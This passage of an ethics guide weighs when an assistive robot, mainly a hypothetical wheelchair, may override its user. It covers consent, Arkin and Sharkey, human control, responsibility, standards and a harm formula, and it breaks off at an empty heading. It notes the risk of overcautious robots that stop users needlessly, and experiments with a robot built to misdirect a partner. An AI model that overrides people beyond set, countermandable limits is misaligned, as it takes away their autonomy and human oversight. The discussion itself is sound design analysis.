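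### Consent given in advance

A user might agree in advance to let a robot override her later decisions, much as Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship had passed the Sirens. This agreement justifies an override only if she was competent, understood what she was agreeing to, and had a real alternative, and if the agreement covers the present situation. She must also not have withdrawn it, unless she deliberately agreed that she could not withdraw it for a stated time.

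The competent adult could meet these conditions easily. After a bad fall, she might choose a setting that makes the chair ignore her commands for a few seconds at any drop, because she knows she gets impatient. The override then enforces her own decision. But many wheelchair users depend on an insurer or a health service to pay for their chair. If the only model on offer has a stop she can't turn off, her signature on the form isn't good evidence that she agreed to the override, because she needed a wheelchair and had no other option.

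The resident may have agreed to the feature before she became ill. Philosophers disagree about how binding such agreements are. Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier choices should govern her care in dementia because they express what she valued over her whole life. Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient may now have interests her earlier self did not foresee, and that carers should attend to them. The disagreement hardly matters when the chair stops the resident at the top of a staircase, since she would not have wanted to fall at either time. It matters much more if she once agreed that the chair should "keep her safe" and it now keeps her out of a garden she loves. If her daughter signed the form, the daughter may have had legal power to decide in her interests, but the designers should then defend the feature as protection for the resident rather than as her own choice.

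The bystander has not consented to a chair that swerves, and the user can consent to its risks only for herself.

### Hooker's conditions for interference

In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) asks when one agent can interfere with another without violating its autonomy. He was mainly thinking of people who restrain robots, but he states his conditions for agents in general, so an evaluator can also apply them to robots that override people.

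Hooker treats a decision to act as a conditional "action plan". Someone who crosses a road to catch a bus has decided to cross if the stop is on the other side and no cars are coming. If a friend drags her out of the way of a car she has not noticed, the friend's action is consistent with her plan. Under Hooker's principle of autonomy, it is wrong to adopt a plan that one is rationally bound to believe is inconsistent with another agent's ethical plan.

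A wheelchair user who pushes the joystick forward near a kerb may want to go down it, or may want to go forward only if the floor continues. Stopping the chair is consistent with the second plan but prevents the first. The chair cannot tell from the push alone which plan she has, but it can find out by slowing, indicating the drop and checking whether she pushes again.

The designers do not know any particular user's plan when they write the software. Hooker discusses a similar problem in a footnote about someone who throws a bomb into a crowd without knowing whose plans he will destroy. To cover such cases, Hooker adds a principle of joint autonomy, which forbids a plan that is bound to conflict with the ethical plans of a group taken together. A company that sells thousands of wheelchairs knows that some users will want to go down kerbs. If it gives them no way to insist, it seems to violate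 this principle, even though it cannot name anyone whose plan it will frustrate.

Hooker also allows coercion that prevents unethical behaviour, provided it prevents nothing else. A passer-by may grab a mugger's arm, but may not tie up and gag a man who is about to lie on his tax return, because this would also stop the man from doing many innocent things. A wheelchair that stops its user from ramming the bystander would therefore have to let her drive away from him straight afterwards, rather than switch itself off for ten minutes.

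When nobody can prevent a wrong without also preventing innocent actions, Hooker requires implied consent. For example, a householder may tie up a burglar who is wrecking her house if she is rationally bound to believe that he would restrain her to the same degree if she were wrecking his, and if that would be a coherent plan for him to have. The burglar does not have to say that he agrees, because the householder infers his consent from what he would do in her place. The restraint must also satisfy other ethical principles.

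These conditions work best for the competent adult. They are little help with the resident, because Hooker's theory is about agents who act for coherent reasons, and it is unclear whether she is doing so. The law on capacity is more useful for deciding that.

Hooker's justification of coercion also carries a danger. He holds that unethical behaviour has no coherent reasons behind it and is therefore not an exercise of agency, so preventing it cannot violate anyone's autonomy. If a care robot's designers classified smoking as unethical, they could let it take away a resident's cigarettes and claim that this did not violate his autonomy. Hooker could answer that his tests concern the consistency of a person's reasons, not the designers' tastes, and that coercion can be wrong on other grounds. But it is not obvious that a machine should apply those tests to a stranger's behaviour.

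### Arkin's case for giving machines authority

Machines can be faster, steadier and better informed than the people they overrule. A wheelchair's sensors, for example, can check the floor many times a second without getting tired or distracted. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the American roboticist Ronald Arkin applies this argument to killing. He does not expect armed robots to be perfect, but he argues that they could behave more ethically on the battlefield than human soldiers do, and so reduce civilian casualties.

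Arkin compares robots with real soldiers, who are often in no condition to make good moral decisions. ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008) reports US Army medical findings that troops who were stressed, angry, anxious or grieving, or who had handled the dead, were more likely to say that they had mistreated civilians. According to Sharkey, Arkin gives six reasons why robots could do better. They need not protect themselves, so they can take risks that a soldier would not. They may have better sensors, and they can combine information from several sources faster. Their designers can leave out emotions that distort judgement. They need not share the tendency of people under pressure to see what they expect to see. They could also monitor and report the behaviour of everyone else on the battlefield.

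Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software between the part of a weapon that suggests an action and the part that carries it out. The governor blocks any attack that breaks the laws of war or the mission's rules of engagement, and any that those rules do not require. It then compares the expected damage to civilians with a table of how much is acceptable given the target's military importance. In one of Arkin's examples, described in the ASIS International article, a robot pilot finds a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered. It holds its fire and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

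Most of this would replace a soldier's decision rather than override it. The robot would override someone if a commander ordered the attack at the cemetery and it refused. This is perhaps the most appealing part of Arkin's proposal, since the robot would only be refusing to kill. But the philosopher Andreas Matthias pointed out that the military could countermand the governor whenever it judged the need was great enough, which made the governor more of an adviser. He also noted that the governor could not question its orders, whereas a soldier can refuse an immoral command.

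Arkin's argument does not automatically apply to other robots. Unlike a frightened soldier under fire, a wheelchair user approaching a familiar kerb is probably calm. She also knows where she wants to go, information the chair lacks. An evaluator has to make a new comparison for each use, between the robot and the people who would otherwise decide.

### Sharkey's case for keeping robots out

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at Sheffield, draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that some decisions require an understanding of the social situation, because the right answer is ambiguous and depends on context. Robots lack this understanding and are unlikely to acquire it soon, so she thinks people should keep them out of roles that call for such decisions. She adds that people remain responsible for any such decisions they delegate. Her examples of these roles include supervising children,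 deciding which of an old person's activities to prevent, and tending a bar, where the robot has to decide whom to stop serving.

Sharkey does not object to every robot that intervenes. Alan Winfield and colleagues built small robots that moved to stop other robots, which stood in for people, from falling into a hole. Winfield's team called their robots "minimally ethical", but Sharkey thinks they were handling safety, because they only had to understand their physical surroundings. By this standard, a wheelchair that detects a drop its user hasn't seen is making a safety decision. Deciding whether to let her continue after she has seen the drop is different, because it depends on what she wants and why.

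In replying to Arkin, Sharkey uses another of Matthias's points. The rules of engagement in Kosovo permitted soldiers to fire on a person about to commit an act endangering life, if there was no other way to prevent it. To apply that rule, a robot would have to work out what somebody intends, which a list of constraints cannot do for it. Arkin had tested his governor only in simulated missions. Sharkey also describes later experiments in which Vanderelst and Winfield programmed one robot to warn a partner who was heading for the wrong target, and another to send the partner the wrong way. The same technology can produce either behaviour, so showing that a robot can behave well does not guarantee that its owner will want it to.

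*Do We Need Ethical AI?*, a Conscious Entities blog post responding to Sharkey's paper, has good answers to some of her arguments. It distinguishes good acts from good agents. A chess computer plays good chess without wanting to win, and a robot could likewise do the right thing without deserving praise. The post adds that simple rules cover nearly all real cases. A driver who tries not to crash, and to minimise the impact if a crash is unavoidable, will rarely need moral philosophy. This is a strong reply to the view that a robot must be a moral agent before it may stop at a staircase, but a weaker one to Sharkey's point about understanding, because the robot still has to recognise which rule applies.

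Her claims about what robots can do date from 2017. Computers have since become much better at interpreting language and images, so an evaluator should not rely on her paper to determine what a current robot cannot understand. However, a robot's ability to describe a quarrel between a nurse and a patient does not show that it can settle the quarrel.

Arkin's supporters can also ask who would decide if the robot did not. In a care home at three in the morning, that may be one tired nurse with thirty residents, or nobody. Sharkey accepts that robots can sometimes give people help they would not otherwise get. But if the home is short of nurses because it bought robots, the shortage is a poor argument for giving the robots more authority.

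The same dispute arises on a larger scale over weapons. In *The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) distinguish narrow from wide arguments about consequences. Arkin's argument that robots could reduce civilian deaths is narrow because it is based on the casualties in each battle. A wide argument would also include arms races, wars that leaders start more readily because fewer of their own soldiers are at risk, and fighting that moves too fast for people to control. Arkin has said he would not oppose a ban if robots proved unable to reduce civilian deaths, but a wide argument could support a ban even if they succeeded.

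Another objection concerns dignity. As Amoroso and Tamburrini present it, a person facing a weapon that selects its own targets can never appeal to the humanity she shares with whoever is on the other side. Conscious Entities regards people's disgust at robots killing or constraining them as irrational, but it takes seriously the worry that people who treat machines as human may start treating humans as machines. The objection from dignity seems weak for a brake at a platform edge, since nobody wants to plead with it. It has more force when a locked wheel keeps the resident from going into the garden, because a nurse who said no might change her mind after hearing why it mattered.

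Arkin is right that robots should be compared with real people, including their failings, and Sharkey is right that some decisions need more than good sensors. Arkin's argument supports letting the wheelchair detect the drop and slow down, while Sharkey's supports leaving the next decision to the user or someone who knows them.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, put "meaningful human control" at the centre of the international debate on autonomous weapons. Almost everyone can support the phrase, partly because it is vague. Amoroso and Tamburrini make it more specific by defining the human's role. They argue that she has to be able to stop the machine from doing something unlawful or disastrous, that her role has to make it possible to hold somebody responsible afterwards, and that a moral agent, rather than a machine, has to make the decisions that affect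 people's rights.

For weapons, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a five-level scale of human control from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the highest level, a person selects the targets and starts every attack. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, a program selects the targets and a person approves them. At the fourth, a program attacks while a person watches and can abort. At the lowest, a program attacks with no further human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the two highest levels by default and allow lower ones only as internationally agreed exceptions. Their main example is a defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles.

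Amoroso and Tamburrini are more permissive about surgery. Some surgical robots override the surgeon by correcting hand movements or keeping the instrument out of a forbidden region. They accept such overrides as long as the surgeon can countermand them. They also accept robots that perform a chosen task under supervision. ROBODOC, for example, mills bone according to a plan made before the operation. An experimental robot called STAR has stitched pig intestine better than expert surgeons on several measures, but it needs closer supervision because soft tissue, unlike bone, moves with breathing and blood flow. The amount of supervision needed therefore depends on the task, the surroundings and what the robot can do.

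The contrast with weapons makes sense because a patient has usually agreed to the operation and the surgeon is trying to help her, whereas a weapon may kill someone who has agreed to nothing. The surroundings matter too. For a wheelchair, a busy pavement is less predictable than a care home's corridors, just as intestine is less predictable than bone in surgery.

The surgical model, in which the surgeon can countermand the robot, does not fit every override. The surgeon does so for the patient. A wheelchair user who countermands a stop at a kerb is risking her own body, which is also acceptable. But if the chair has stopped because she is about to hit a bystander, letting her countermand it would defeat the purpose of the stop. Somebody else must then have control, such as a supervisor, or people who set narrow limits in advance and can change them after the chair makes a mistake. Setting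 limits in advance is a weaker form of control, because nobody can correct a particular mistake in time. That is tolerable for a brief stop, which the user can reverse by backing away, but it would not be for a weapon.

A person may also have the power to overrule a machine without being free to use it. In Quartz's *Can we trust robots to make moral decisions?*, the ethicist Wendell Wallach discusses systems that help doctors choose treatments in intensive care. A doctor can reject the advice, but if the patient then dies, a lawyer will ask why the doctor ignored the machine. Wallach suggests that the machine may become the real decision-maker. Care staff could be in the same position if their employer said they could release a locked wheelchair but would be held responsible for any fall that followed. An evaluator should find out whether people can overrule the robot and what happens to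 them when they do.

People may also trust the machine too much. Amoroso and Tamburrini want surgeons to be trained to resist the tendency to prefer a robot's proposal to their own contrary judgement. If the robot proposes several strategies, the surgeon has to understand why it proposed them and have time to compare them, or she will be approving a strategy she cannot assess.

### The responsibility gap

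In 2004 Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. People are normally responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour and control it. Once a machine changes its behaviour through experience, its makers can no longer predict or control it, and its operators may never have been able to, so nobody meets the conditions for responsibility when it causes harm.

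Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it unfair to blame the programmers for choices they could not foresee, or the commanding officer for choices she did not control. He also thought nobody could hold the weapon itself responsible, since punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow held that a war can be fought justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe the legal version of the problem. A conviction for an international crime usually requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, but a weapon could do something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, without anyone having had any of these.

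The gap is narrower than it seems. If engineers set the wheelchair to stop at any drop deeper than 5 centimetres (an invented figure), they chose that threshold and can answer for it, even if they did not foresee a particular stop. If the chair instead learned from its user's driving, they would still be responsible for releasing a chair whose behaviour they knew they could not predict. Sharkey cites Deborah Johnson's example of a landmine. The people who laid it remain responsible even if they are far away when someone treads on it, and they would still be implicated if a set of rules determined whether it exploded.

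In *Ethics and Authority Sharing for Autonomous Armed Robots*, Gros, Tessier and Pichevin distinguish causal responsibility, which a faulty toaster can have for a fire, from moral responsibility, which only a conscious agent can have. They suggest that the person nearest the robot in the chain of command who authorised its use should answer for what it does. To the objection that robots cannot suffer punishment, they reply that punishment is meant to change or compensate for bad behaviour, and engineers can change a robot's behaviour by reprogramming it. This leaves out the victims, who may want somebody to admit that what happened to them was wrong, and reprogramming the robot does not give them that.

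Hooker goes further and calls the responsibility of machines a "nonproblem". He thinks people should stop asking who is truly responsible and instead design incentives that produce good behaviour, such as making manufacturers pay for defects no matter how careful they were.

ETHICBOTS similarly replied that the law can assign liability without proof of full control or blame, much as it does with a dog's keeper. This is a good answer for injured people, who should not have to wait for philosophers to agree about blame before their hospital bills are paid.

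Liability is a less complete answer for someone whom a robot wrongly overrides but does not injure. If the chair keeps her out of the garden all summer, she probably wants an explanation and a change to the settings more than money, and the party who pays may be unable to provide either. Liability also comes too late to justify the authority. A company that budgets for compensation and keeps making the same wrongful overrides has complied with the rule, but it has not shown that it was entitled to override anyone. Nor does paying compensation remove responsibility for an unlawful killing.

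Specifying a surgeon's supervisory duties before the operation, as Amoroso and Tamburrini propose, could fill part of this gap. If the robot then causes damage that she could have averted by carrying out those duties, she may have to answer for it. If she did carry them out, responsibility can pass to someone else. But a nurse told to watch thirty wheelchairs, like the captain with several ships to monitor, can't supervise them all adequately, so assigning her that duty only determines who will be blamed.

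### What the evaluator should know before going on

An evaluator should be able to answer all of these questions before anyone writes a detailed specification, rather than leaving any for the designers to work out later.

| Question | An answer that lets the project continue | An answer that should stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the robot override, and about what? | A described group of people, in a short list of situations | Anyone, whenever the robot calculates that something is unsafe |
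| Is the purpose to protect the person, protect others or carry out the person's own earlier wishes? | One stated purpose for each kind of override, with evidence for every premise | The purpose changes whenever somebody questions a premise |
| If the danger is only to the person, what if she understands it and insists? | The robot gives way, unless someone has properly assessed that she cannot make this decision or she agreed beforehand that it should not | The robot holds out against a competent adult who never agreed to that |
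| Would a warning, a slower approach or a human helper be enough? | The designers have compared these with the override and can show where they fall short | Nobody has considered them |
| Does the override depend on reading somebody's motives or way of life? | No, or a person who knows the situation makes that judgement | Yes, and the robot makes it alone |
| Who can countermand a mistake? | Someone with the time, knowledge and freedom to do it, or else people can easily undo the mistake | Nobody in time, and the mistake may kill or permanently harm someone |
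| Who answers for a wrongful override that injures nobody? | A named person or body with the power to change the robot | Nobody, or the person whom the robot overrode |

These questions support giving the invented wheelchair limited authority. It may slow the competent adult and stop her at a drop, but it must let her continue once she has seen the drop and insists. It may hold the resident at the top of the stairs for longer if someone has assessed her understanding of stairs and a carer can come and release her. It may stop either user from hitting the bystander, whatever she says, but it must not swerve into him to save her.

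If the makers cannot give acceptable answers, they should stop work on the override. They may still be able to sell the chair without it, using the same sensors to sound a warning at every drop while the user stays in control.

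## Specifying the authority and finding its ethical risks

Nobody can test a permission such as "The chair may intervene near a drop". If the chair stopped two metres short of a shallow doorsill, a tester could not say whether it had acted as intended or exceeded its authority. Designers have to replace the permission with a specification precise enough that two people watching the same event would agree on whether the chair had kept to it.

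### Writing the specification

A specification for an override should cover at least seven items. The table gives an example of each for the hypothetical wheelchair at a drop, using invented numbers.

| Item | Competent adult | Resident with dementia |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The chair is heading for a drop deeper than 5 cm and has come within 1.5 m of it | The same, but the longer hold below applies only at staircases that staff have marked on the chair's map |
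| Evidence | Two different kinds of sensor report the drop in three successive readings, 20 milliseconds apart. If only one does, the chair warns her but does not brake | The same, plus an assessment from the past three months that she cannot make decisions about stairs |
| Action and force | Slow to 0.5 m/s, then stop 10 cm from the edge, braking at no more than 2.5 m/s². Never steer, and never block reversing or turning away | The same |
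| Duration | Until she countermands the stop or turns away | Until a carer releases the chair or she turns away. The chair calls one carer immediately and another after two minutes |
| Countermand | She lets the joystick return to the centre and pushes it forward again, twice if the drop is deeper than 20 cm. She can also switch the feature off | A carer on duty, in person |
| What she is told | The joystick vibrates, and a small display shows the depth of the drop and how to continue. The chair speaks only if she has chosen that | The same, and a recorded voice tells her that a carer is coming |
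| Record | Speed, joystick position and sensor readings around each override, and whether she countermanded it. No pictures. She decides who sees it | The same, plus how long the carer took. Her representative and an outside reviewer can see it |

At drops that staff have not marked, the chair applies the same rules to the resident as to the competent adult, because her assessment covers only stairs. Stops to avoid hitting a bystander need a separate specification, because the user should not be able to override them.

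Changing one item often means changing another. In the 40 milliseconds that three readings take, a chair moving at 2 metres per second covers 8 centimetres, so the sensors have to detect the drop from almost 1.6 metres away. The 10-centimetre margin at the edge reduces the user's time to respond from 2 seconds to 1.8.

The limit on braking affects the chair's top speed. A chair moving at speed v and braking at a constant rate a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 2 metres per second and 2.5 m/s², this is 0.8 metres. But a user with weak trunk muscles might slide forward in her seat under that much braking, a risk that an engineer might easily miss but a physiotherapist would probably notice. Halving the braking rate doubles the stopping distance to 1.6 metres, which is further than the 1.5 metres at which the chair reacts, so her chair's top speed would need to be lowered to about 1.8 metres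 per second.

The countermand lasts until the chair has passed the drop, unlike LUCI's, which runs out on a timer. However, a user with a tremor may make the gesture, releasing the joystick and pushing it again, without having noticed anything. A longer or more complicated gesture would prevent that but would be harder for someone with arthritis. Designers can settle this only by letting people with tremors and people with arthritis try it.

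*Future Intelligent Autonomous Robots, Ethical by Design* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Holstein and Pelliccione, 2021) recommends telling people how much control they have. The display shows this during an override, but users should also learn it before they accept the chair.

### Asking what people value

IEEE 7000 is a voluntary standard for building ethical values into a system's design. The engineers' association IEEE published it in 2021, and international standards bodies adopted it as ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022). Its process begins with the people the system will affect.

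There is some reason to talk to the people affected before showing them any list of hazards. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, describe students in Vienna who assessed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group, which had read a list of ethical values that included privacy, named privacy as the main issue. Another group had not seen the list but visited the shop and talked to the customers, who cared most about getting help quickly. Because the groups differed in both respects, the exercise does not show whether the list or the visit made the difference. Still, talking to people first has little downside for a wheelchair maker.

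The standard has the project team and the other participants answer three questions, each based on a moral theory. The utilitarian question is what would get better or worse if many people used the system. Wheelchair users might mention fewer falls, but also missed buses because the chair is slow at kerbs. The virtue ethics question is how long-term use would affect people's character. A user might become timid, or become reckless because she expects the chair to prevent accidents. The duty ethics question is which of their own principles the participants think the system affects and want society to keep. One such principle might be that an adult should not need permission to leave her own house.

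In three case studies, participants answering these questions named an average of 16 to 19 values each. Students assessing a telemedicine company's product found 54 ways it could violate values and 63 ways it could promote them. The team groups the answers under a few core values and uses law and philosophy to fill in what people left out. Managers and representatives of those affected then rank the core values. They must consider whether the organisation is using people merely as a means, and whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking. But ranking safety above freedom of movement does not determine how many unnecessary stops are acceptable to prevent one fall.

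The team next turns each value into a requirement, preferably with a threshold that somebody can test, and looks for threats to it. For the wheelchair, one chain might run as follows:

1. **Core value:** freedom of movement.
2. **What it means here:** going down a kerb that the user has chosen to go down.
3. **Requirement:** the chair moves within one second of her countermand (an invented figure), and she can give it with the control she already drives with.
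4. **Threat:** she drives with a head switch and cannot make the joystick gesture.
5. **Control:** the chair accepts an equivalent signal from the switch.

The team numbers every link and records the chain in a Value Register, so an evaluator can trace a line of the design back to the person who asked for it.

Some requirements concern the organisation rather than the machine. Spiekermann and Winkler point out that a shop whose app has a help button must hire enough staff to answer it. Likewise, the resident's hold depends on a carer coming, so the organisation must have enough carers on duty, including at night.

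The process works best before a company has decided what it is selling. In one telemedicine case, the managers had fixed the product's purpose and were reluctant to change it. The chief technology officer of a UNICEF platform estimated that the process would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. Spiekermann and Winkler report that it finds ten times as many harms as ordinary development. That figure comes from Spiekermann's own research, and she was vice-chair of the group that wrote the standard, so independent confirmation would be useful.

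### Searching for hazards with BS 8611

BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, is more useful for finding what could go wrong. It defines an ethical harm as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. An ethical hazard is a potential source of such harm, and the ethical risk depends on how often and how severely people are exposed to the hazard.

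The current edition dates from 2023. According to BSI's *Robots and robotic devices. Ethical design and application of robots* (2023), the revision updated the table of hazards and the clauses numbered 5 and 7, and the other changes were editorial. The basic method therefore probably matches the one that the trade article *BS 8611:2016, ethical design and application of robots* (2017) describes for the first edition. In outline, the evaluator's work goes like this:

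1. Describe the robot, its setting and everyone it may affect, including people who never chose to use it.
2. List the hazards to each group.
3. Estimate the risk from each hazard, in numbers where possible and in words otherwise.
4. Change the design to remove the hazard. If that is impracticable, add a safeguard, and give users information about whatever risk is left.
5. Check each measure, for example by trying it with users, verifying the software or consulting an expert.

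For the wheelchair, slowing down early removes much of the hazard of a sudden stop, and the countermand guards against the wrongful stops that remain. A warning in the manual is the weakest measure, since some users cannot read it. BSI's proposal for the revision of *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices* cautions that the guide's suggested measures may not be enough in every situation. According to the first edition's foreword, nobody can claim to comply with BS 8611, so a maker who advertises an "ethically certified" wheelchair on that basis is misleading its customers.

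To find hazards missing from the guide's table, the team can use HAZOP, a chemical engineering technique in which engineers apply words such as "no", "more" or "late" to each part of a process. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to the ethical hazards of an assistive robot, using hazards from the 2023 edition such as loss of human autonomy and dehumanisation. In the wheelchair's specification, applying "no" to "what she is told" suggests that a blind user could not read the display and would not know why she had stopped. Applying "more" to "duration" suggests that mud on a sensor could keep the chair at a kerb after she has turned away from it. Applying "late" to "action" suggests that the chair could brake with its front wheels already over the edge and tip her out.

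The only participants in the EHAZOP trial were its five authors. The trial shows that a team can carry out the method, but not that the team would find the ethical risks that wheelchair users would find.

The 2016 edition also set the general limit that a robot's ethical risk should not exceed that of a human operator performing the same action. For the wheelchair, this limit depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. A patient attendant who asks before touching the handles sets a higher standard than a hurried one who grabs them. Many users currently have no attendant, so for them the chair introduces a new risk of interference. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues discuss a related objection to testing machines against people, that people often behave badly and that others tolerate harm from a machine much less than harm from a person. An evaluator should therefore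 compare the chair both with a good attendant and with no attendant.

### Hazards particular to overrides

Coercion can be much less obvious than a locked wheel. If the chair pauses for several seconds at every kerb on the way to the pub but at none on the way to the day centre, the user may stop going to the pub even though nobody has forbidden it. HRI Value Compass raises a similar concern about small, repeated moments that weaken a person's ability to decide, and reports fears of "bossy" robots and of care that leaves people feeling confined in their own homes. The evaluator should add up the delays over a week, because each looks trivial on its own.

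An override can also publicly humiliate someone. If a chair announces "Please wait for your carer" in a shop, other customers learn that its user has a carer. The specification therefore relies on vibration and a small display.

A user who expects the chair to find the kerbs may stop looking for them and lose the skill. Even a user who still drives well can become dependent on the feature and no longer dare to go out when it is broken. Menon and colleagues add erosion of confidence to the hazards in BS 8611. If the chair stops a user at a kerb ten times, she may start to doubt herself even if she was right every time. An attendant could check for these changes by walking beside her every few months, if she agrees, while she drives with the feature off.

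Wrongful overrides may fall mostly on certain users. The chair will detect more false drops for someone who lives among broken pavements than for someone in a new suburb, and it may misread a tremor as a series of commands. An average over all users would hide these differences, so the evaluator needs separate error rates for each group. The danger also depends on factors that the drop sensors don't detect. As Winfield and colleagues note, a frail person is at greater risk than a fit one, and a nurse's presence changes the situation.

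Carers and employers may misuse the authority. A care home that is short of staff could mark the garden door as a staircase to keep the resident indoors. The 2016 edition of BS 8611 listed a robot's inappropriate "trust" of a human as a hazard, with malign or inadequate human control as the risk. The chair could guard against false marks by rejecting any mark where its sensors have never found a drop. An employer might want the override records to find out when a user leaves her desk, which is one reason to let her decide who sees them.

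### Millar's tool and hard moral choices

In *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making* (2016), the philosopher Jason Millar proposed a way to decide how much of a moral decision designers should automate. His example is Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who has broken her pelvis and an arm. She rents a care robot, C-bot, so that she can leave hospital early. When she asks it for another drink, it refuses for her safety.

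Millar calls this a hard case, a term he borrows from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In her account, each option in a hard case is better in some respects, and there is no truth about which is better overall. If so, engineers cannot find the right answer by studying the problem longer. They can only choose an option and build it in, which makes the robot a proxy that decides on the user's behalf. Doctors once made such choices for patients, but the medical profession now rejects this as unacceptable paternalism. Millar sees little reason to allow it from designers. In his view, the user should make the choice, since the user has to live with the result.

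Millar also cites a poll by the Open Roboethics initiative about a self-driving car that must kill either its passenger or a child. In the poll, 77% of respondents said engineers did not have the moral authority to decide. They were split between leaving the decision to the passenger and leaving it to lawmakers. Millar's paper does not give the sample size. He warns that even a 99% majority would not entitle designers to build in its preference.

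His argument is weaker for the case in the poll, because Mia mainly risks her own health, while the passenger would be deciding whether a child dies. The difficulty of the case doesn't give the passenger a right to make that decision for the child.

Millar's tool is a form with 12 sections. The designers describe the robot, one user's experience and the feature that causes the problem. They then list their own interests, the harms and benefits to the user, and the interests of other people. They also ask which human relationship the robot resembles and what the norms of that relationship are. Finally, they choose from four kinds of design and give their reasons:

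- **a.** Designers or other experts decide what the robot does, and the user learns very little about it.
- **b.** They decide, but the user gets detailed information.
- **c.** The user gets detailed information and chooses the settings in consultation with experts.
- **d.** The user gets detailed information and controls the robot's behaviour without needing experts.

Millar accepts c or d for Mia. Mia is in her own home, and a home carer normally advises a patient about drinking but does not ration her alcohol.

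The form gives a fairly clear result for the competent adult at a kerb. The designers fear a lawsuit if she tips over. She risks a fall if the chair lets her continue, and a missed bus and considerable irritation if it stops her. The closest human relationship is with a hired attendant, who might say "careful" but would not hold the chair back once she had answered. This supports d, so the specification lets her cancel the stop or turn the feature off.

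None of the four designs suits the resident well. Designs c and d depend on the user being able to choose the settings, while a and b leave the choice to experts who may never have met her. The best solution is probably a version of c in which someone who knows her asks what she wants, sets the hold, and reviews it regularly.

Millar also suggests a safeguard in which C-bot gives Mia a task as demanding as getting up for another drink, and refuses to serve her if she fails. This is meant to reproduce the limits she would face without the robot. The safeguard would not suit a wheelchair, because the wheelchair user could not reach the kerb without her chair, and the same reasoning would therefore justify stopping her anywhere.

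Millar says his tool still needs validation in real design work. He expects ethicists to handle the hardest cases and train designers to handle common ones. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins had argued that brief training cannot enable an engineer to do an ethicist's job. Millar's division of labour seems sensible for the wording on a display, but the hold on the resident should always go to an ethicist.

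### Whom to consult, and when

Consultation is useful only while the answers can still change something.

| Stage | Whom to consult | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the company settles the chair's purpose | Wheelchair users, including some who dislike the idea, and carers | Whether the chair has the override at all |
| While engineers write the specification | Users with different disabilities, physiotherapists and care staff | The trigger, braking, countermand and messages |
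| During the risk assessment | The same groups, plus pedestrians, disability organisations and an ethicist | Which hazards count, and what the designers do about them |
| Before release | Users and carers who had no part in the design | Whether the remaining risks are acceptable |

Residents with dementia should take part themselves, with whatever support they need, because a daughter who fears they will fall may have different priorities. The UK-RAS Network notes in a white paper that involving actual end users can reduce bias and show whether human oversight is practical, though it is less likely to help with opaque software. One contributor to the white paper also found that design reviews rarely leave time for ethical reflection, so a company should schedule these meetings separately from its design reviews.

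*Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (2017), by Heather Draper and Tom Sorell, reports on 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. It is one of the studies that HRI Value Compass draws on. The 123 participants were older people, their relatives and other informal carers, and professional carers. They discussed scenarios in which an older person and somebody else disagreed about how a care robot should be used. Participants preferred persuasion, negotiation and compromise to having the robot impose a result. They tended to put the older person's autonomy above other values, though safety sometimes came first. They also thought that an agreement made before the robot arrived could help settle later disputes.

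These results support a chair that slows down and asks. They are weaker evidence about the longer hold, because the participants were discussing imagined robots and focus groups cannot show what proportion of users would agree. Given that uncertainty, and the outright rejection of restraint that HRI Value Compass reports, the wheelchair's makers should ask residents and carers whether the chair should have the hold, and be ready to drop it.

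### Two bad specifications

Suppose the makers had written, "The chair shall stop whenever continuing would be unsafe." This rule covers every danger, but no tester could show that the chair had broken it. Each engineer would interpret "unsafe" differently, and the cautious ones would probably prevail, since they would expect more blame for a fall than for a delay. The chair would then stop at ramps, doorsills and dark rugs. Experienced drivers would overrule it many times a day, and some would switch it off permanently. If they complained, the company could not tell them whether a particular stop was a fault.

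Suppose they had written, "The chair shall stop at any drop deeper than 5 cm and hold until a carer enters a code." Testers could check this easily, and the chair might pass every time. But a competent adult would have no way to continue on her own, and if she had no carer, she could be stranded at a kerb. In a care home, staff would soon label the chair with the code. The records would look excellent, with hardly any falls or countermands. The fault would show up in long holds and reduced travel, because users who knew they might get stuck would stop going out.

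## Calculating whether overrides do more good than harm

A robot can follow a precise specification and still do more harm than good. For example, a wheelchair that prevents an occasional fall may also stop its user hundreds of times at edges she meant to cross. An evaluator can weigh the falls against the stops with a short calculation, using estimates during design and measured error rates after testing.

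### The basic test

Suppose a fraction p of the commands users give near an edge would cause harm if the chair obeyed them. Let H be the average harm from obeying one of these harmful commands. Let C be the harm from one wrongful override, such as a missed bus or an embarrassing scene, in the same units as H.

A chair that always obeys causes an expected harm of p × H per command. A chair with override authority still causes harm when it misses a dangerous edge, and its wrongful overrides add a further cost:

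p × (1 − sensitivity) × H + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C

The authority helps on balance if this total is less than p × H, which simplifies to:

p × sensitivity × H > (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) × C

The left side is the harm that correct overrides prevent, and the right side is the harm that wrongful overrides cause. Neither side includes missed overrides, because those falls would have happened anyway. This assumes that a correct override prevents all of the harm and causes none, and that people drive as carefully with the feature as without it.

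### The wheelchair's numbers

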